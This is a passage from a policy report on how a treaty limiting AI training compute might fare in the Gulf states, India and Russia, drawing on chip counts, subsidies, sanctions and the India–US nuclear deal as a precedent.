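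The counter-argument is that the Gulf has invested on the assumption that AI will keep growing. Humain wants to handle 7 percent of the world's AI workloads by 2030, according to Chavez, and has begun borrowing for a grid far larger than its present data centres need. A halt to frontier training could leave it without customers after it has built the substations. DataVolt's chief executive told Martin that the world would be short of computing power for the next ten years. He has a commercial interest in saying so because he has capacity to sell, but a government that shares his view will see a training limit as a threat to a national industry.

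The severity of that threat depends on whether customers want the chips to train models or to run them. Humain's cloud helps the Saudi Ministry of Commerce with inspections and fraud detection, and its Qualcomm hardware is for running models. A training limit would not affect that business. It would do much more damage to a 500-megawatt site meant partly for training Grok, though xAI could switch many of the chips there to answering users' questions if demand for existing models was high enough.

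The Gulf states would find Plan A much easier to accept than MIRI's draft. Under Plan A, chip stocks and AI abilities would keep growing for some years, so the owner of a data centre begun in 2027 could still find tenants. MIRI's draft could restrict both. Existing chips might keep their value for longer, since fewer new ones would replace them, but that would suit the Emirates better than Saudi Arabia, which would be left with a small stock and a large power bill. Saudi Arabia would have a strong reason to delay signing until its chips had arrived, or to demand a guaranteed allocation first.

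Both governments would probably accept a limit that the United States and China had already agreed on, as long as they could keep buying chips to run models. They would be much less likely to help bring one about. Together they have promised to invest more than $2 trillion in the United States, which gives them access to the president and gives him a reason to listen. If they expected to lose from a training limit, they would do better to lobby against it in Washington before the two powers agreed than to refuse it afterwards.

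## India's domestic computing power and the nuclear precedent

India has much less AI hardware than the Emirates, but it has needed less permission to get it. Indian companies can import Nvidia's chips without a general licence from BIS, so the US government has had no reason to negotiate over each shipment as it did with G42 and Humain. This has let the Indian government assemble a pool of subsidised chips for Indian developers. American companies and Indian conglomerates are planning far larger data centres, mostly to serve customers abroad.

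Unlike the two Gulf states, India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons, and in 2008 won the right to buy foreign reactors and fuel while keeping part of its nuclear industry closed to inspectors. An Indian government facing a treaty on computing power might well ask for a similar arrangement.

### The IndiaAI Mission

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, about $1.25 billion at the time. (A crore is ten million.) The government invites companies to bid to supply GPUs, the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, and subsidises the hours that approved users rent. It does not own most of the hardware.

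The pool soon passed its first target of 10,000 chips. It stood at 34,333 in May 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), and at 38,231 in March 2026, according to the news agency IANS (2026). These totals include chips that companies have offered but not yet installed. Only about half were installed around the middle of 2025, by the count in Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

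Growth has been slower since. In February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that 20,000 more GPUs would arrive "in the coming weeks", according to the government's Digital India website. In October officials were still describing a bidding round for 10,000 GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The fullest count is an undated table from IndiaAI, the government division that runs the mission. It lists 45,081 chips from 14 bidders.

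Users pay an average of about ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) an hour per chip. Renting an H100 costs ₹92 an hour, according to Lokmat Times. The government covers 40 percent of the cost of most work, but Outlook Business reported that it pays the whole cost for companies developing approved foundation models, the large general models on which others build applications.

Start-ups, small businesses, universities and government bodies can all apply. IndiaAI's *Are You Eligible?* sets fairly low requirements. A researcher can qualify with 150 citations, and start-ups need official recognition, which is open to companies incorporated in India within the past ten years. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies and 27 to academics. By August the number of projects had reached 237, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a news agency report of a government reply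 in parliament.

The government has also chosen 20 proposals for foundation models. Sarvam AI, the start-up with the largest allocation of chips, has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Other companies have released models for speech, video and Indian languages. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* says that some of the Indian models beat leading foreign ones on regional tests, especially at understanding documents. But *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, an October 2026 report by the American research firm Rhodium Group, finds that India has struggled to build frontier models from scratch, which makes Chinese models attractive as a starting point.

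### What the pool could train

About 24,400 of the chips in IndiaAI's table are Nvidia H100s or H200s, which count as one H100-equivalent each. Another 8,192 are newer B200s, counting as about 2.3 each, and 5,548 are Google's Trillium chips, counting as about 0.9. The other 6,900 or so are mostly older or smaller and add about 3,300 H100-equivalents. If the bidders have installed everything they offered, the pool has about 51,000 H100-equivalents.

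The next table gives training times at 50 percent utilization. It includes a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second) that the government has ordered for a state data centre in Delhi. ANI does not give the numerical precision for that figure, so 16-bit is assumed here.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| State system ordered for Delhi | About 1,100 | 21 days | 5.8 years |
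| Sarvam's allocation | 4,096 | 6 days | 19 months |
| Chips offered by Yotta, the largest bidder | About 27,000 | 21 hours | 87 days |
| The whole pool | About 51,000 | 11 hours | 46 days |

The last row is theoretical, because the providers' data centres are spread over six cities and linking them for one run would be very hard. Yotta's row is more realistic. The company alone offers more than half of the pool's computing power, though it may also divide its chips between sites.

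India has already given one start-up, Sarvam, enough computing time to exceed the limit in MIRI's draft. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s came with a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore. The lowest bid for an H100 that Business Standard reports is around ₹140 an hour. At that price, the subsidy would pay for about 72 days' use of all 4,096, or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 50 percent utilization, which is three times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Experiments and failed runs would have used some of this, so the finished models may have taken much less computation to train.

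IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* puts the total subsidy allocated to all users at about ₹1,326 crore. At the same price, that would buy about 95 million H100-hours, enough for fewer than two frontier training runs of 10^26 FLOP. In its August reply, the government gave a much lower figure of 9.3 million GPU-hours for the 237 projects. That figure may leave out the model builders, or it may count hours per eight-chip server rather than per chip.

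In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), a cloud consultant said that more than 60 percent of the start-ups asking for access want to run models rather than train them. He also complained that leases are limited to seven days, which is awkward for anyone who needs longer to adapt a model. A research executive added that many of the chips are poorly suited to frontier training.

A training limit would change little for these users. It would immediately affect Sarvam and the other model builders, though they could still adapt foreign models. MIRI's draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model, an amount of computation Sarvam's chips could complete in about 14 hours.

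### Idle chips and foreign customers

Even at these prices, India is not using all the chips it has. A senior official told Business Standard that demand was too low and that the government would probably encourage the providers to sell computing time to anyone in the world at commercial rates. In the latest bidding round, the government plans to buy five years of computing time from the winners in advance and pass it on to users as they apply.

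Idle chips are a bigger risk to limits on computing power than busy ones, because a developer trying to avoid the limits needs a host with spare capacity and a reason to sell it. Indian providers have both. Rhodium Group expected Chinese developers to want to rent India's surplus as long as American rules on remote access left a gap. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of that gap three weeks later, but Indian data centres can still rent small clusters to Chinese customers without a licence.

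### Chips designed and made in India

Every chip in IndiaAI's table comes from one of five American companies: Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. The government has been open about its dependence on foreign chips. Digital India describes GPUs as advanced equipment "primarily manufactured in one country", presumably Taiwan.

India wants home-grown GPUs within two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*, and plans to sell two Indian-designed processors, SHAKTI and VEGA. The state's own supercomputers use Rudra servers, which a government computing centre designed and Indian companies assemble, but their processors come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The government told Parliament that it was only contemplating an Indian processor for the next generation.

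Manufacturing has made more progress. By August 2026 the government had approved 12 semiconductor projects with a total investment of ₹1.64 trillion (about $18 billion), and three had begun commercial production. The first plants to open, such as Micron's at Sanand in Gujarat, package and test chips whose circuits were printed elsewhere. Business Today's *Semicon 2.0 notified* (2026) reports that a second programme, worth ₹1.27 trillion, followed that month and covers design, factories, equipment and materials. The aim is to meet 75 percent of India's chip demand by 2030 (IANS's *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026)). India could reach that target by making chips for cars, phones and appliances while still importing all its AI chips.

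The most advanced chip plant under construction in India is Tata's, at Dholera in Gujarat, which will make chips at 28 nanometres and coarser. TSMC makes the H100 with a process several generations ahead. Google's first AI chip, a 28-nanometre design from 2015, could run models but not train them. It performed about 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a twentieth of what an H100 can do.

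A plant like this will not help India match the frontier, but it could matter under a treaty with a low limit. Suppose Indian engineers designed a 28-nanometre training chip with one-fiftieth of an H100's speed. Fifty thousand of them would equal 1,000 H100s in theoretical speed, and Tata plans a factory large enough to make that many in days. Fast memory, networking and software would all be serious obstacles, and the cluster would waste a great deal of power. Still, this possibility is a good reason for MIRI's draft to define "advanced" chips as those made at 28 nanometres or finer, which happens to cover the best process India is about to have.

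Under the draft, India would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy more chipmaking equipment, even as a member. India's government has just put billions of dollars into chip factories, so it would find this requirement harder to accept than a limit on AI training.

### The larger campuses

Companies have committed more than $300 billion to Indian data centres over the past year, according to Rhodium Group, which expects operating capacity to at least triple within three years. In February, the Press Information Bureau (2026) announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve customers from data centres in India. Land and construction are also cheap, and Mumbai is the second-cheapest large data-centre hub in the world to build in, after Shanghai.

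Google announced in October 2025 that it would invest $15 billion over five years in a gigawatt-scale AI hub at Visakhapatnam on the east coast, with the Indian conglomerate Adani and the telecoms company Airtel as partners. Reliance, another conglomerate, is building a data centre at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Yotta, already the pool's largest provider, plans 95,000 Nvidia GPUs in Delhi, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race*.

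The table counts Yotta's chips as GB300s because the article's summary does not name the chip model. For Google's site, it uses the same ratio of chips to power as for Stargate UAE.

| Planned site | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the IndiaAI pool | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotta, Delhi | About 240,000 | 5 | 10 days |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | 1.1 million | 22 | 2 days |
| Google, Visakhapatnam, at 1 gigawatt | About 2 million | 40 | 28 hours |

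As in the Gulf, many of these plans will be delayed or scaled back. A typical Indian data centre needs 30 to 40 separate approvals. Power is cheap to generate but hard to deliver, and in the second quarter of 2026 India had to discard 11 percent of its solar output because the grid could not carry it. State governments have offered land and electricity in return for jobs that data centres are unlikely to create, so Rhodium Group expects some states to revise the terms.

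Since domestic demand is weak, most of this capacity will serve global cloud companies. Rhodium concludes that a country in this position cannot be neutral between the United States and China, whatever it says about non-alignment. That may go too far, since India has long bought weapons from Russia while drawing closer to Washington. But the new sites will give India a large industry that depends on American customers as well as American chips.

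### What "sovereign" means in India

In government releases, "sovereign" AI mostly means models that Indian companies build and own. India has much less computing power that its government could direct without another state's permission.

Little of India's computing hardware clearly belongs to the state. Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026) reports that the National Supercomputing Mission has installed 40 machines with a combined 68 petaflops. Supercomputers are usually rated at 64-bit precision, at which an H100 reaches about 67 trillion FLOP per second, so the 40 machines roughly match 1,000 H100s. The system on order for Delhi would bring the total to about 2,100 H100-equivalents, or about 2 percent of the roughly 100,000 that India had in 2025.

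The IndiaAI pool is larger, but part of it depends on American companies. Two of the 14 bidders, Ishan Infotech and Sify, are offering capacity on Google's cloud, and Google has to obey American law. Their chips make up about 15 percent of the pool's computing power. Other bidders list chips that Amazon designed and rents through its own cloud. That leaves at most about 44,000 H100-equivalents with other providers, nearly all of them Indian.

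India does not need American permission to use those 44,000 chips for its own purposes. In an emergency it could probably requisition them, and no BIS rule would stop it from training a model of any size. But India would depend entirely on the United States to replace the chips when they wear out.

The share under Indian control could rise or fall as the campuses open. If all three were built as planned, the existing pool would be about 1.5 percent of the combined total, but Indian companies would own around 40 percent, mostly at Jamnagar. New Delhi would have a good deal of influence over how Reliance, as an Indian owner, used its chips. At Visakhapatnam, Google would presumably control the software.

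Training limits would therefore be easier to apply in India if American law already bound the companies running the largest sites. Applying them to Indian-owned sites would need India's agreement.

### India's position on global rules

India was among the countries that complained about the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, although the cap would have offended it before restricting its plans. A middle-tier country's allocation was 49,901 H100-equivalents. The IndiaAI pool was much smaller than that when the rule came out and has since, by coincidence, grown to almost exactly that size. The rule would have constrained India later, since Jamnagar's planned 1.1 million H100-equivalents are more than three times what an approved local operator could have held at the end of 2027.

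The rule was still an insult to India. In 2018 the United States had put India in A:5, its trusted group for other sensitive exports, but the new tiers ranked it below countries such as the Netherlands and alongside Yemen. In February 2025, a month after the rule was published, Narendra Modi and Donald Trump promised a joint roadmap for building large American-designed AI infrastructure in India. Three months later BIS stopped enforcing the rule.

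India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune (2026) described this as a sign of warmer relations after a quarrel over Indian purchases of Russian oil.

India used the summit, its best chance so far to shape global rules on AI, to argue for wider access. The United States, China and Russia supported the summit's declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed it. The total later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site.

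The text starts from the principle that humanity should share the benefits of AI. Its seven themes include making AI resources more widely available, economic growth, science, and secure and trusted systems (Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*). It also calls for respect for national sovereignty and describes secure and robust AI as the basis for public trust and economic benefit. It does not limit the size of training runs, provide for inspections, or commit anyone to stop a dangerous project. The initiatives it mentions are voluntary.

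The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a separate set of promises by leading AI companies, also place no limits on training. The companies agreed to share information about how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Vaishnaw considered the summit a success partly because it had attracted more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, according to NewsX.

India might still accept a training limit. Summit declarations need the agreement of many governments, and the United States would hardly have signed one that restricted training. But India has consistently asked for more computing power, distributed more widely. Vaishnaw said in 2025 that technology "should not be left in the hands of a few". A treaty that gave the United States and China permanent control over everyone's chips would conflict with that principle, even if both countries were bound by the same training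 limit.

Access to frontier models, which Plan A would offer, would help to win India over. Rhodium Group expects India to ask the United States for reliable use of these models, stable tariffs and a strategic role in allied production. A middle-power coalition could offer India equal rules and more influence, because India has most of the population such a coalition would need.

### How India gained nuclear trade and kept its weapons

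The NPT allows nuclear weapons only to the five states that had tested one before 1967. India had not, and it refused to sign the treaty, calling the distinction discriminatory. Signing would have permanently barred India from having nuclear weapons while its neighbour China kept a growing arsenal.

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Countries that exported nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common export rules. From 1992 the group required most buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, and in 1998 it openly tested nuclear weapons. For decades it had little access to foreign reactors and fuel, so it developed its own reactors from earlier Canadian designs.

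The United States changed course in 2005, largely because it wanted India as a partner against a rising China. Under the plan that followed, India declared 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building civilian, and accepted permanent inspection of them by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The other eight stayed closed to inspectors, along with its fast-breeder reactors and the rest of its weapons programme. India would decide for itself whether any new reactor was civilian.

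In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which acts by consensus, granted India an exemption that let it buy reactors and uranium for its inspected sites without signing the NPT. In return, India promised to keep its pause on nuclear testing and tighten its export controls.

Critics said the deal rewarded India for staying outside the treaty. India was so short of uranium that its reactors were running at around half capacity, and critics pointed out that each tonne it imported for a civilian reactor freed a tonne of domestic uranium for weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put India's arsenal at 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025. India might have built the extra warheads without the deal, but inspections at its civilian reactors did not prevent them.

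Supporters could reply that India already had the bomb and was not going to give it up, so inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting hardly any. Trade also gave India something to lose if it tested again, and it has not done so since.

### Dividing data centres in the same way

Under a similar arrangement for computing power, India would first declare the sites used by its companies, universities and foreign tenants. The coalition would inspect these sites and allow them to buy chips. The armed forces and intelligence services would keep some data centres closed to inspectors.

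The first step would be fairly easy. IndiaAI already publishes how many chips of each type its providers offer, which is more than the Emirates disclose about G42's purchases. The largest new sites will belong to well-known companies that need American chips, so these companies would have good commercial reasons to accept inspection if the alternative was an embargo.

India would also be easier to hold to its side of the bargain than it was in 2008, because it had its own uranium and reactor designs then but has no AI chips of its own now. A reactor closed to inspectors can make plutonium for decades, and the plutonium lasts for thousands of years, but a closed data centre would need new chips every few years to stay useful for frontier training. The coalition could stop delivering those chips. It could also require India to destroy or account for chips retired from declared sites. Otherwise,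 old civilian chips would pass quietly to the military, as domestic uranium did.

The nuclear precedent fits AI poorly because the danger is different. Other states could tolerate more Indian warheads because India already had some, and deterrence worked much the same with 180 warheads as with 70. MIRI fears a single training run that produces an AI nobody can control. If that fear is right, inspecting nearly all of India's chips would offer little reassurance, because one successful run in an uninspected building would defeat the agreement.

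The closed building could be small. One percent of the IndiaAI pool, about 500 H100-equivalents, could exceed 10^24 FLOP in 46 days. Even 1,000 H100s, with cooling, would use about 1.5 megawatts, no more than a large hospital. Seismographs around the world can detect a nuclear test within minutes, but a training run produces no such signal, and the trained model can be copied onto a few drives.

A closed site would also weaken inspections elsewhere. A developer could train a model up to the legal limit at a declared site, where inspectors would see only lawful work, then carry the file to the closed site and continue training there. A thousand H100s could add 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's limit for further training, in a little over two days.

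One solution is to cap the number of chips at the closed sites. At 50 percent utilization, 64 H100-equivalents would need a year to reach 10^24 FLOP, and 6,400 would need a year to reach 10^26. (A developer using 8-bit numbers might need only half as many.) An exemption of 64 chips would be of little use to India's armed forces, because even many ordinary military applications need more. They might accept 6,400. An exemption of that size would be unacceptable under MIRI's draft but tolerable under Plan A. By the May 2026 count, it would add about 2 percent to the chips that Plan A already expects to escape tracking.

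As algorithms improve, any fixed exemption would become more dangerous. Even at the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, an exemption of 6,400 chips would have to shrink to about 80 within four years to give the same protection. Nuclear negotiators did not face this problem, because a bomb needs roughly as much plutonium now as it did in 1974. India would be unlikely to sign a treaty that reduced its military computing as other countries' research advanced, unless the treaty also slowed that research.

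India might more readily accept inspections that revealed less. Inspectors could stay out of a military data hall except for occasional checks that its servers had no fast links between them. Without those links, a large training run would be impractical, but the chips could still run existing models. Inspectors might also read sealed meters that record only total computing, similar to the tracking G42 plans. Either method would show outsiders something about India's military systems, which the nuclear deal did not require at the reactors India kept closed to inspectors.

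India's acceptance of inspections would depend heavily on who the inspectors were. The International Atomic Energy Agency has staff from many countries, and India could accept it as an international body. MIRI's draft, by contrast, calls for American and Chinese inspectors. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, after a border clash killed 20 of its soldiers, and Rhodium Group notes that India is willing to use security powers against Chinese technology companies. India would be very reluctant to admit Chinese officials to its data centres, even at civilian sites. New Delhi could more easily defend admitting inspectors from third countries.

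China is also an obstacle to the exemption. In 2008 it complained about the nuclear deal but did not block consensus. Since 2016 it has blocked India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. MIRI's draft would give China a seat on the Executive Council, where it could veto any special terms for India alone. The United States would also have less reason to fight for such terms than it had in 2008, because it would be running the agreement with China.

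Other governments would ask for the same treatment. Pakistan wanted a nuclear deal like India's and did not get one. The suppliers could refuse, though this caused some resentment. Refusing would be harder under a compute regime, because the Emirates are already considering military data centres inside mountains and every nuclear-armed state could claim that its deterrent needed protected computing. Ten closed sites with 6,400 H100-equivalents each would hold 64,000, more than the whole IndiaAI pool.

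India's best argument may be the same as in 2005, that it will not sign unless its terms are met. It endured more than thirty years of restricted nuclear trade before the suppliers gave way. It could not wait nearly as long for chips, because the ones it has would be out of date within a few years. But the coalition might not be able to wait either, because if algorithms kept improving, a determined holdout could break a low training limit in those few years.

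## Russia as a possible host for banned training

Russia probably has fewer AI chips than India's subsidised pool, and American companies are barred from selling it more. It could still attract a developer looking for somewhere to do banned training, because it has nuclear weapons, a veto in the UN Security Council and little trade left for the United States to cut off. None of the three plans discussed earlier covers Russia at length, so any account of how Moscow would respond to a training ban is mostly inference from its hardware, its laws and its past conduct.

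### How many AI chips Russia has

No reliable public count seems to exist, but a few large purchases give a starting point.

Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia's main buyers of AI hardware were Yandex, the country's largest internet company, and Sber, the state-controlled bank that leads its AI effort. According to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025), they imported Nvidia chips, networking and storage, and assembled their supercomputers in Russia. The Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, included five of these machines in November 2021. Together the five had about 4,600 Nvidia A100s and 1,200 older V100s, or roughly 1,600 H100-equivalents.

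Universities have far less. Moscow State University's AI supercomputer, MSU-270, started work in 2024 with around 100 accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online*. Its advertised 400 petaflops is about 4 petaflops per chip, matching Nvidia's highest figure for an H100 using 8-bit numbers. HSE University in Moscow owns the tenth-fastest machine on Russia's own list of supercomputers. At 3.5 petaflops, it is probably equal to about 50 H100s, and the university says it needs more computing power.

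The largest documented purchase came through India. Between April and August 2024, the Mumbai drug company Shreya Life Sciences exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Japan Times (2024). The shipments were worth $300 million, and specifications for 998 of the servers listed H100s, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That model holds eight GPUs, so the 998 servers would have contained about 8,000 H100s, five times the capacity of the Yandex and Sber machines.

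The table shows how long each group of chips would need for training at 50 percent utilization.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-270 | About 100 | 8 months | 64 years |
| Yandex and Sber machines of 2021 | About 1,600 | 15 days | 4 years |
| Servers from Shreya, April–August 2024 | About 8,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
| All of these together | About 9,700 | 2.4 days | 8 months |

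The total is about a fifth of the IndiaAI pool. It leaves out anything Russia bought through other countries or in other months, so the true figure could easily be several times higher. But some of the hardware may have broken down or left the country.

The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* concludes that Russian companies can adapt existing models on small clusters but cannot train large ones from scratch. That conclusion is probably right for frontier models but too pessimistic for smaller ones. If one owner had all 8,000 H100s from India, it could repeat a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about 12 days. But two trading companies imported those servers, and the public record does not show who uses them now. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes an earlier Russian plan for supercomputers with 10,000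 to 15,000 H100s each, any one of which would at least equal everything in the table.

### What sanctions have done to supply

In 2022 the United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia, including some foreign-made chips that rely on American equipment or designs. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan soon imposed their own bans. By 2024, Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI had fallen 84 percent from their pre-war level, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of UN trade data republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. China and Hong Kong supplied 92 percent of these imports that year, up from about 22 percent in 2021.

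The fall was probably smaller than 84 percent, because the figure leaves out some shipments through third countries, as the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* points out. Russian companies also dispute Russian customs data showing that imports of Intel and AMD processors fell from 537,000 in 2023 to 37,000 in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%*.

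Sanctions seem to have limited the number of GPUs Russia can buy more than they raised prices. The declared value of the servers from Mumbai was about $34,000 per GPU, only 8 percent more than the price Scher and colleagues give for an H100. The final users probably paid more, since middlemen take a share. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive, told the Journal that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale".

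India considers these exports legal, according to The Decoder, so Indian authorities have little reason to stop them. China is a larger source of restricted goods in general. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* covers about $1.5 billion of China's exports of such goods to Russia. They included GPUs, amplifiers, ordinary processors and many other parts, so AI chips for data centres may have been a small share.

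The largest recent American penalties concern China. Fortune (2026) reports a $252 million penalty against the equipment maker Applied Materials and $95 million in payments by the chip-design software company Cadence. BIS describes the indictment of three Supermicro executives as the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever, with billions of dollars' worth of servers passing through South-East Asia. The Russian cases are smaller. The US Department of Justice announced that a court had sentenced a manager at an American freight company to 18 months in prison for helping Russia evade export controls. Another court sentenced a man from Delhi for conspiring to send aircraft navigation equipment to Russia through India.

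Such cases may frighten American sellers, but they have little effect on a trader in Mumbai or an importer in Moscow who stays away from the United States. The US government could extend its November licence requirement to India, but that would punish a partner in Pax Silica over a few thousand servers.

Russia can't replace the imports itself. It designed its two families of server processors, Elbrus and Baikal, but TSMC manufactured them, and more than 300,000 Baikal chips remained in Taiwan after the ban. The target for Russian factories is 28 nanometres by 2030, according to the Journal, while Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* gives an even less ambitious target of 65 nanometres. In January 2026 Sber bought 41.9 percent of Element, which makes about half of Russia's microelectronics, but its chips are for weapons and industry, not data centres.

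### Chinese models and Russian engineers abroad

Russian developers have reduced their need for hardware by starting from models that others trained. T-Bank, a large private bank, built its T-lite and T-Pro models by taking Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and training them further on Russian text. The bank estimates that this saves up to 90 percent of the cost of training from scratch. Yandex's models processed only 54 percent of the text on the company's own cloud platform in the first half of 2026, while Qwen processed 21.2 percent and DeepSeek 13.5 percent, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026).

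This reliance may explain why Russians disagree so widely about how far behind they are. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, put the gap between Russian and Chinese models at about half a year in September 2026, according to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026). A government-backed centre at HSE University had put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China, according to Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. Both estimates could be roughly right, because a country that adapts each new Chinese model can always have something nearly as good, even if it would need years to build an equivalent alone.

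Under a training limit, adapting existing models is also the easiest violation for Russia to commit. MSU-270 alone could reach MIRI's cap on further training, 10^23 FLOP, in about 23 days. But a Russian developer would need a strong model to start from. If the United States and China both enforced the limit, their companies would stop releasing larger models, and Russia would have only the already public ones to improve.

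Russia has also lost many of the people who could do this work. Officials say at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and have not returned. Anna Fedosova, a founder who now works in Prague, told the Journal that 70 to 80 percent of the most talented AI workers had gone. That is one emigrant's guess, but employers in Russia also complain of shortages.

The loss of one company may matter as much to Russia as the loss of workers. Arkady Volozh, who founded Yandex, set up the cloud company Nebius in the Netherlands. Nebius, which has also reserved space at Neom in Saudi Arabia, signed a multi-billion-dollar contract in 2025 to supply computing power to Microsoft. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) argues that no company based in Russia could have won that contract. By comparison, investors put only $70.7 million of venture capital into Russian AI in 2025,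 according to the Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia*. At the price Scher and colleagues use, that sum would buy about 2,300 H100s.

### The AI law and foreign tenants

On 26 July 2026 Putin signed Russia's first federal law on AI. It covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters and creates two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national". The main provisions took effect in September, and the rules for the two categories follow in March 2027.

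A model in either category must process users' requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia. Its developer must be a Russian company in which the state, or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship, controls more than half the votes, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). The model must also comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". In return, the developer can receive state support, and the government may reserve some uses for these models.

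A national model can use foreign components under an open licence, so a version of Qwen could qualify. The developer of a sovereign model, however, must be able to reproduce the whole process of building it, including the training. Alibaba has not published everything needed to retrain Qwen, so developers would probably have to train a sovereign model from scratch. If the government insists on sovereign models for important uses, the law will increase Russia's demand for training chips.

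A foreign developer could not own a sovereign or national model, though it could hold a minority stake in a Russian company that did. But it would not need either status for a model it only wanted to train in Russia. Law firms summarising the law mention no cap on training runs and no permit requirement, and Pepeliaev Group says the law's specific duties apply only to developers of sovereign and national models. As described, the law would not stop a foreign company from renting a Russian data centre, training a model there and taking it home.

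The law would still push foreign tenants towards Russian-owned data centres. A foreign-owned data centre could not run either kind of privileged model, so it would lose some of the best customers in the country. A foreign partner in a sovereign model would also have to give its Russian partner everything needed to repeat the training, including methods it might want to keep secret. Both conclusions are inferences, because the government has not yet written many of the detailed rules.

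### What Russia could gain as a haven

Existing sanctions make the usual penalties for staying outside a compute regime much weaker against Russia. Russia already can't legally buy AI chips from American companies, and its AI services have few foreign customers to lose. New penalties would hurt mainly if China and India joined in, since both kept trading with Russia after 2022.

Electricity is cheap, but Lokshin's finding on production costs suggests that this is a small advantage. The 9,700 H100-equivalents in the table would use about 15 megawatts, while Russian data centres had about 2,600 megawatts of grid connections in April 2024. Suitable sites are harder to find. Finding land for a 60-megawatt data centre in Moscow or St Petersburg can take up to three years, but a training cluster can be far from its users, so land could probably be found sooner elsewhere.

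Renting out chips would add little to Russia's income either. Desperate developers might pay $10 an hour for each of 10,000 H100s, about ten times the subsidised price in India. If the chips were busy all year, Russia would earn about $880 million, less than it gets from a week of oil and gas exports. It would need far more chips before the rent mattered to the national budget.

Russia might gain more from attracting skilled researchers than from collecting rent. A training ban would stop some of the world's best AI researchers from doing the work they wanted, and under MIRI's plan they would face arrest if they did it abroad. Russia gave asylum to Edward Snowden, the American intelligence contractor who leaked secret documents in 2013, and later made him a citizen. It could promise researchers similar protection, but it is doubtful that many would accept, given how many Russian engineers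 have left the country's labour market.

Russia's strongest incentive to host banned training is probably bargaining power. It has few ways to force the United States and China to consult it about AI. If a project in Russia could ruin their agreement, both would have to negotiate with Moscow, perhaps about sanctions or Ukraine as well as computing. Russia might gain this leverage just by making a credible start on a dangerous model, even if it never finished one.

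### Why a developer might stay away

A developer with billions of dollars would find too few chips in Russia and have to bring its own. Its most valuable property, the trained model, would then be within reach of the Russian security services. Russian law gives the state broad powers to monitor networks and obtain data. Kiselev thinks no global corporation wants to expose its clients' information, let alone its own, to Russian agencies. A company breaking a ban might not worry as much about clients, but it would be especially keen to keep control of a model that other governments considered dangerous.

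The outsiders most likely to carry out banned training in Russia are therefore a small group with nowhere else to go, or a foreign government that believed it could restrain Moscow. A Russian state project is more likely than either, since it would not have to fear the host government. It would have the hardware in the table and whatever Russia could import, but not the foreign money or talent that make a haven attractive.

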